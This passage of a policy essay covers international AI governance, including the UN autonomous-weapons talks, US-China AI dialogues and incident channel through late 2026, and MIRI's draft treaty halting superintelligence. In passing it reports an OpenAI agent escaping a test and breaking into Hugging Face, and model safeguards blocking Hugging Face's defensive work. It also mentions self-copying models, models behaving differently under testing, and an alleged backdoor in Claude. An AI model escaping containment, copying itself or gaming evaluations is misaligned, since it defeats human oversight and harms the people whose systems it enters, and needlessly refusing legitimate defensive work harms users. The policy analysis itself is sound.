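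The ICRC's view seems more accurate. The experts' earlier mandate was also to work by consensus on an instrument of undecided status, so after three years, whether it should be binding is still open. The new mandate does at least aim for a complete instrument instead of a set of elements.

Russia raised the final objections, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States had also worked to weaken the text and preferred voluntary norms. Because Russia held out to the end, nobody learned whether the United States would have blocked a treaty mandate alone.

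### What the weapons talks suggest about an AI treaty

Supporters of a weapons treaty may now negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster bombs in 2008, and both times they produced a strong treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can still make a weapon less acceptable and stop its parties from using it. But five European states bordering Russia or its ally Belarus have recently left the landmine treaty, which shows how hard it is to keep a ban when a dangerous neighbour has not joined.

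Leaving a forum that requires consensus would be a poor solution for frontier AI, because the race would continue almost unchanged if a hundred countries with no frontier developers promised not to build superintelligence. The United States and China would have to be parties, but they would not need the consent of 126 other governments to begin. The consensus rule is therefore a good argument for starting an AI treaty with a few countries and inviting others later.

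The failure in Geneva is also only moderate evidence that the great powers would reject limits on frontier AI. Armies already want autonomous weapons for current wars, and the people those weapons endanger most are usually on the other side. An AI that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it. If leaders believed that, they would have a selfish reason to accept limits, which they mostly lack for autonomous drones. If they saw superintelligence mainly as a better weapon, they would probably behave much as they did in Geneva.

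### The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. One is a panel of 40 scientists and other experts who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Each year the panel summarises the evidence on AI's benefits and risks for governments, without telling them what to do.

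The UN panel could still help rivals agree on how serious the danger is, since Beijing may trust its findings more than a warning from an American company. Its main weakness is that it cannot make a developer reveal an unreleased model, so its reports could lag behind what the leading laboratories already know.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The General Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The planned outcome of each session is a summary by its co-chairs. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. It also excludes military AI, which would make it an awkward place to negotiate limits on a technology that both leading countries see as a source of military power.

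### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to share AI with developing countries, which might otherwise depend on a few foreign companies.

The proposal included no limit on training runs and no system of inspection, so it would not restrain a race. It could still matter to a later treaty, because an organisation that shared models and offered training could reward countries without frontier AI for staying out of the race. But Washington would probably distrust a body that China had designed and that was based in Shanghai, particularly if it also helped check compliance.

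The American position is a more immediate obstacle. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This makes a strong UN regulator very unlikely under the current administration, though it does not rule out a direct agreement with China.

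### The call for red lines

Days before Kratsios spoke, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at the General Assembly a public appeal to governments called the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people, ten of them Nobel laureates, signed it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. Three research and policy groups organised the appeal.

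The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning things AI must never do or be used for. They also wanted strong enforcement and an independent organisation to carry out the agreement. They suggested bans on, for example, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

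Some of these bans would affect a race much more than others. A ban on mass surveillance would restrict how a government used a finished model. A ban on self-copying could slow development, because a company might have to show that a new model would not copy itself before the company could release it or even use it internally. But this ban would be harder to verify than a compute threshold, since inspectors would need to test the model, and a capable model might behave differently during a test.

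No international agreement has followed the appeal, and its signatories' deadline is less than a month away. Before the appeal, the European Union had prohibited some uses of AI, and the United States and China had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November decision in Geneva postponed the question of binding rules on autonomous weapons until after the deadline.

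Early in 2026 the U.S. Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Senator Adam Schiff responded with a bill to write those limits into law. The bill covers the American military's use of AI, so it would not limit what companies could train even if Congress passed it.

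## The United States and China: from a 2024 meeting to the Shenzhen summit

The United States and China can make an agreement without the United Nations. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to alert each other to serious AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these promises is legally binding, and none limits which AI systems a company may train.

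The two governments have usually described their agreements in separate statements, which do not always match:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Officials discussed AI safety, and the US raised China's misuse of AI | Officials discussed AI risks, and China objected to American technology restrictions |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same |
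| **Beijing, May 2026** | The presidents discussed "guardrails" | The governments will start a dialogue on AI |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue, an incident channel and a new name for AI | A dialogue, an incident channel and a planned memorandum on military crises |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans should be involved in military decisions | AI should stay under human control |

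### Two modest steps in 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to formal government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest". Part of the problem was that the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

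The two sides also wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China could therefore count the meeting itself as progress, while the United States had fewer results to point to.

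In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest AI commitment the two countries have made, because it names a particular decision and both governments published it. It required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. The two leaders provided no way to check compliance and did not define human control, so it is unclear whether a president who had three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would count as being in control.

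The two governments had also agreed to a second round of the Geneva talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but more than two years passed without one.

### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to start talking again

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. Trump told reporters that they had discussed "standard guardrails". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that there are no standard guardrails. The Next Web reported that the visit produced no signed text on AI.

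The preparations were confused. In early September, two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead AI talks in the middle of the month (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). A White House official replied that no such meeting was on the calendar. Bessent then met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, and China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The ministry was evidently not counting the 2024 Geneva meeting.

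Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade talks. This could help if the two sides want to trade concessions on chips or tariffs for limits on AI, but neither man's office tests AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. Without such agencies, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

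### Washington, September 2026: the incident channel

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue would include another exchange by November. China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

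The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name refers to AI in general, not specifically to superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to use it, but China's official news agency was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

The channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on since Lima, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. For example, if an American company found that one of its models had copied itself onto servers abroad, the announcement leaves open whether Washington would have to tell Beijing, how quickly, and whether it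 could withhold the company's name.

A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, a quick call might stop China from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, the caller might have to hand over records of what the agent did, and those records could reveal how capable the model was and how badly the company had secured it. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off, on a larger scale, in arms inspections.

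Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that companies and researchers know the most about frontier AI, but only governments have the authority to handle an international crisis. A president might therefore pick up the phone without knowing what had gone wrong. Xiao recommends starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later.

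### Shenzhen, November 2026: an understanding that only one side described

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

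China's official readout, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not contain this understanding. In its only sentence on AI, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence presents this as Xi's view, not as something the countries agreed, and does not mention military decisions or the incident channel.

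Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Governments leave much out of these summaries, and China's also omitted chip controls and the trade truce. Xi's sentence is consistent with Bessent's account but does not commit China to any military rule, so Beijing could later deny having accepted one. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is firmer because both governments published it.

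Bessent's wording also varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human. Under the last version, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The United States probably meant something close to the narrowest version, since its diplomats spent the same week in Geneva weakening a proposed text on autonomous weapons.

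### What pushed the two governments to talk

Companies released much more powerful models in spring 2026, and officials became more worried about what these models could do. In June, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. By July, the United States and China were planning talks on the risks of their increasingly powerful models and the tensions from competing over them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

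Then an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with American models, but that their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The incident gave both countries an example of an AI accident that spread from one company to another, and of Chinese technology helping to contain an American failure.

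ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. An Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, and another warned of a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The day before the Washington summit, Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international rules.

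Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and finally a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with an alert system and left the rest for later. This order is easier politically because a government can promise to report accidents without giving up any capability. It also means the two countries have not yet had to discuss verification.

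American voters may also have had some influence. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% too slowly. The poll came out after the September agreement and so can't have caused it, but public concern was already growing by September. AP-NORC also did not ask people to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. Many voters who want slower development might still oppose a limit they thought China would break.

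### What holds them back

Trump has said repeatedly that he does not want strict rules. On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's call for human control.

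The contrast is probably larger in speeches than in policy. Xi publicly called for safety and human control at the two summits, but he did not offer to limit the size of Chinese training runs or to admit inspectors. China also gives up little by calling for safeguards while Trump is rejecting them. Nobody knows how Xi would respond to a specific American offer, because Washington has not publicly made one.

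Chips are the most concrete dispute. Roytburg reports that looser American export controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). That week the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, where they can rent chips they cannot import.

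In principle, the United States could offer chips in return for limits on AI. The concession on Pacific bases that Japan received in 1922 is a precedent. But every chip sold to China would add to the computing power that a treaty had to monitor, and would help China catch up if the treaty collapsed. An offer would also have to include chips that China wants. The best chip it can currently buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is building its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States is losing its best bargaining tool.

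Both governments also fear falling behind. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Even Amodei, when he announced his company's slowdown, warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. American anxiety grew in the summer, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. A smaller lead could make an agreement more attractive to the United States, which would have less to give up, but so far it seems mostly to have made Americans want to develop AI faster.

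Each side also accuses the other of acting in bad faith. American companies say that Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, wrongfully use the output of American models to build cheaper products with fewer safeguards, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Bessent has suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, which China's commerce ministry called "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. These accusations matter for a treaty because monitoring equipment has to run on the same computers as the AI, and a government that suspects a backdoor in a rival's chatbot is unlikely to welcome the rival's device in its data centres.

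### What Chinese and American analysts make of it

Xiao blames both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese AI as a threat, while Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not publicly set out what it wants from them. She suggests starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, since neither government wants them to have AI-designed germs or powerful hacking tools. She also advises against imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, advice the United States ignored in November.

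Other Chinese analysts see value in the meetings themselves. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability more durable. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, expects future summits to bring stability but little substantial progress. He says China has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once.

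American analysts are more likely to ask whether the talks will restrain anyone. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". An American participant in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua is a little more hopeful. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he says the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, which was also true of the nuclear treaties.

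Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, has a harsher interpretation and thinks Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen's description of China's step-by-step approach fits this view, but it also fits a sensible strategy for dealing with a partner who might renege. The INF and START treaties also moved in stages, but those stages had dates and inspectors, and the AI talks have neither. If AI keeps advancing at its current speed, a process that produces one vague sentence every two months will probably be too slow, even if both sides are sincere.

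### How far this resembles the aftermath of the Cuban crisis

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI incident channel to the hotline of 1963. The comparison is fair in that both were easy first steps that placed no limits on either country. But the hotline was more definite, because Washington and Moscow signed an agreement that specified its circuits and equipment, while the published accounts of the AI channel give no purpose beyond "incidents".

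The rest of the comparison is weaker. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just been through the same crisis, and each knew that it had frightened the other. Most of the alarming AI events of 2026 happened at American companies, and nothing Xi has said publicly shows that they changed his view of the danger. An American accident that Chinese leaders learn about from the news or through the channel is unlikely to create the same shared fear.

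The test ban also came quickly after the hotline because diplomats had already spent five years negotiating it and knew which obstacle to work around. American and Chinese officials have announced no comparable negotiations on limiting AI training. If a serious accident frightened both leaders next year, their diplomats would have to start almost from nothing. This is a good reason to begin technical work on definitions and verification now, even while neither president wants a treaty.

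Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably dominate, because the countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January and officials have left the question of extending it for that meeting. The presidents could still make useful progress on AI without accepting any limits. They could publish the same sentence about military decisions, name the officials who will answer the incident channel, and agree on a short list of events that each side must report.

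## The MIRI draft: a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a full draft treaty to stop the AI race in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft's fifteen articles would halt the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely, which MIRI thinks might take decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime.

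MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely kill everyone, including its builders. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of Congress were among those who had asked MIRI for concrete proposals. Miotti (2023) had already proposed the draft's central idea, a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. MIRI's text also covers chips, research and the use of military force.

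### A ban that does not depend on intentions

Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence, to let anyone in their territory develop it, or to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove intent, which they might have to do under the Biological Weapons Convention.

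### The training limits and the arithmetic behind them

The draft limits training compute. MIRI would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can predict them before training. The draft measures hardware in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and lets anyone keep up to 16 of these outside monitored facilities. The last column below shows how long training would take on 16 H100-equivalents.

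| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP** | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| **10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP** | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| **Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP** | Banned | More than 5 years |
| **Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an older model** | Banned | More than 6 months |

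If the chips run at 40% of capacity, 16 of them perform 16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. They reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The ceiling is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes about five years. MIRI estimates about a week and two years, because it assumes 50% use and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Either way, a small undeclared cluster could reach the monitored range within three weeks but would need years to reach the ceiling.

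A larger hidden cluster would be much more dangerous. MIRI thinks a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the ceiling in 29 days and more than twelve times the ceiling in a year. Enforcing the ceiling therefore depends on finding clusters of this size, which MIRI is not confident anyone can do.

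The ceiling is also low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the ceiling allows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the sensible response is to brake. It admits that even a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be "a gamble", because someone might build superintelligence with less.

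Between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, and a treaty could not recall those. The draft instead limits further training of older models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would prevent large improvements but not ordinary adjustments.

For a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, so one at the bottom of the monitored range would cost roughly $10,000. An American university might therefore need a Chinese official's permission for a $10,000 experiment. Exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing would help, but Congress would probably still find this rule very hard to accept.

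### Gathering the chips

Under Article V, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips but could keep using them remotely. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if fast connections linked them, so a company could not avoid the rule by spreading them out.

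The deadline looks unrealistic. The United States needed about three years just to open its chemical plants to inspectors, and MIRI's draft would require it to find and move privately owned hardware as well. MIRI suggests that governments could instead declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those with more than 10,000 over the next thirty. This would be more practical, but it would give cheats longer to hide smaller clusters.

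Article VI would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under Article VII, inspectors would continuously check how declared chips were being used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

MIRI also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its chip industry, which would give other states a very long time to respond. MIRI rejected this because people would lose the use of today's AI, and because it thinks governments can track chips well enough. With the chips intact, however, a government that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run almost immediately. To limit the damage, the draft allows caps on annual chip production and concentrates chips in places that other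 states could disable.

### Why MIRI would ban research too

A training ceiling alone would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run four years into the treaty would match one that used 81 (3<sup>4</sup>) times as much compute at the start, or about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

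The parties could lower the limits every year. To keep blocking the same level of capability, they would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of one H100 after four years. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would by then have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that such monitoring is possible and thinks it would be wrong to try.

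Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. MIRI adds that recent progress appears to be much faster than threefold a year.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers:

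- methods for training a model across many small, scattered clusters, which would make the 16-chip limit easy to evade;
- better AI chips, which use less electricity and are therefore easier to hide;
- new ways of manufacturing chips, which could create a supply that nobody tracks.

Officials would let scientists do some of this research under supervision and ban anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Article IX would require each country to have an agency to enforce the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk companies.

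Many people will object that a ban on research is illiberal. MIRI agrees that banning research is normally a bad idea but points out that governments already do it. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" for this reason. Scher, the draft's lead author, also concedes that American courts have never settled whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. The government dropped the best-known case, about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, in 1979.

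The nuclear precedent is weaker than MIRI suggests. Governments have always controlled most research on nuclear weapons, whereas AI methods are already in textbooks and commercial products. A ban would interfere with the ordinary work of many companies and universities, even if officials interpreted it narrowly.

The ban would also be hard to enforce. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so governments could watch most of the important ones. But it admits that a few people trying a different approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Scher calls verification of the research ban "a pretty tough part" of the plan and warns that it would become much harder if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then have to check how existing models were used as well as what people did.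 AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so the problem is more serious now than when MIRI wrote the draft.

A ban could still be very useful even if some research continued, because most researchers would obey the law and companies would have little reason to pay for discoveries they could not use. If the ban cut annual progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, the ceiling would weaken by a factor of about five over four years instead of 81. At that rate the ceiling would not last for decades, but the parties would have much longer to adjust it.

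### Who decides, and who could block an inspection

Article III would give control to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to its decisions, and they could invite other countries to join. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, test new models and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately for up to thirty days. Article XIV would let the council amend the treaty without the other parties' approval.

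These rules would let the treaty keep up with AI much better than the Council of Europe's convention, which can be amended only if every party agrees. But other countries would accept obligations that the United States and China could later rewrite. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a 15-member council make most decisions by majority vote. The newer arrangement better reflects where power lies, but it would probably cause even more resentment than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

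It also creates a serious problem for inspections. Under Article X, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The chemical convention gives an accused state no such veto, and MIRI's earlier version required only a majority.

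The same flaw affects disputes under Article XI. A party must answer a complaint within five days, after which the council can demand more monitoring, order the party to give up chips or call for sanctions. But the United States and China can each veto a finding against itself. To detect violations by the other, each would have to rely on its own intelligence, on the inspectors permanently stationed at declared sites, and on whistleblowers, who would have to be offered asylum by the parties. Negotiators could fix much of this by excluding the accused country from the vote.

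### States that stay out, and the use of force

MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The draft is therefore also meant to restrain states that never sign. Parties would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or chipmaking machines. States that joined would get supervised access to chips, which MIRI hopes would persuade most governments to sign.

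If that failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, when there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. It would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the action to take territory or change a regime. The council would review the action only afterwards.

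The obvious objection is that this could start a war. MIRI replies that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that clear rules would deter violations and make attacks easier to limit. It cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals.

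This reply is reasonable for a small state with one secret data centre, but not for the United States or China. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but Beijing would be unlikely to keep that promise while American missiles were hitting Chinese data centres. A state could also launch a strike because it was mistaken about what a data centre's chips were doing.

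The low ceiling makes the danger worse because the draft presumes that an unauthorised run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a project costing little more than a million dollars could in principle justify an attack. Article XII requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking government would make that judgement first. The legal basis for attacking a state that never joined is also doubtful, since the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one.

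### Leaving the treaty

Article XV lets a party withdraw on much the same grounds as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. The departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

MIRI wants to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The concern is sensible, but the remedy would probably discourage the most important states from joining. The United States would have to agree to give up much of its computing industry if it ever left. A great power determined to leave would probably also keep its chips and dare the others to act. MIRI suggests that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, but the draft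 treaty does not include this.

### What a halt would cost, and whether the risk justifies it

MIRI acknowledges the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose commercial or military secrets, and technology companies and financial markets would suffer.

MIRI also concedes that governments could abuse the power to control chips and track researchers, but argues that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence and, through it, everyone else. That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker defence of these particular powers, which governments might hold for decades. MIRI suggests narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards, but the draft leaves most of the details to each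 country.

People who think the danger is exaggerated will see little reason to accept these burdens. MIRI replies that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against much smaller risks. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI surpassed humans at every task.

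If the risk is 10%, MIRI is right that very large sacrifices would be justified. But most respondents in that survey gave a lower figure, and all these numbers are judgements. A treaty would not remove all the risk, because someone might cheat successfully, and enforcing it could cause a war. Leaders would have to compare the danger of racing with the danger under the treaty.

MIRI argues that a halt would be harder to arrange if governments waited until the danger was clearer, as others would prefer. There would be more chips to find, and governments would have had time to build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would also have to control how people used it. These are strong reasons to prepare early, even for someone who isn't yet convinced that a halt is necessary.

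MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not exist. It expects this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss.

### The route from transparency to a halt

The draft's authors do not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. They describe a possible path that begins with steps that cost little:

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
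|---|---|
| **1. First promises** | Renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips, and fund research on verification |
| **2. Regular exchanges** | Open secure channels, disclose their most important AI systems and data centres each year, and give notice of large training runs |
| **3. Negotiation** | Negotiate limits and test ways of checking them |
| **4. The halt** | Put the full agreement into force with other countries |
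| **5. Preparation** | Work on AI safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power |
| **6. Resumption** | Build superintelligence using the solutions they have found |

By December 2026, the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage. They had not announced a shared system for tracking chips or a promise to give notice of training runs.

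The largest step is from exchanging information to banning million-dollar training runs. MIRI proposes no intermediate cap, but one would probably make that step easier. Under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for example, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the cap, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of that size. The parties could then lower the cap as their inspections improved. But a higher cap would permit much more capable models, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

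A gradual approach also gives governments time to cheat. Scher warns that a state expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre before they arrive. Chip tracking should therefore start as early as possible, because sales records from before the negotiations would make it harder to hide chips once a treaty seemed likely.

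## A US-China pause: Plan A and a model of how long it could last

MIRI proposes halting AI development for as long as safety requires, perhaps for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less strict proposal called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China would slow AI development from 2029, pause it for five years from 2035, and allow superintelligence around 2040.

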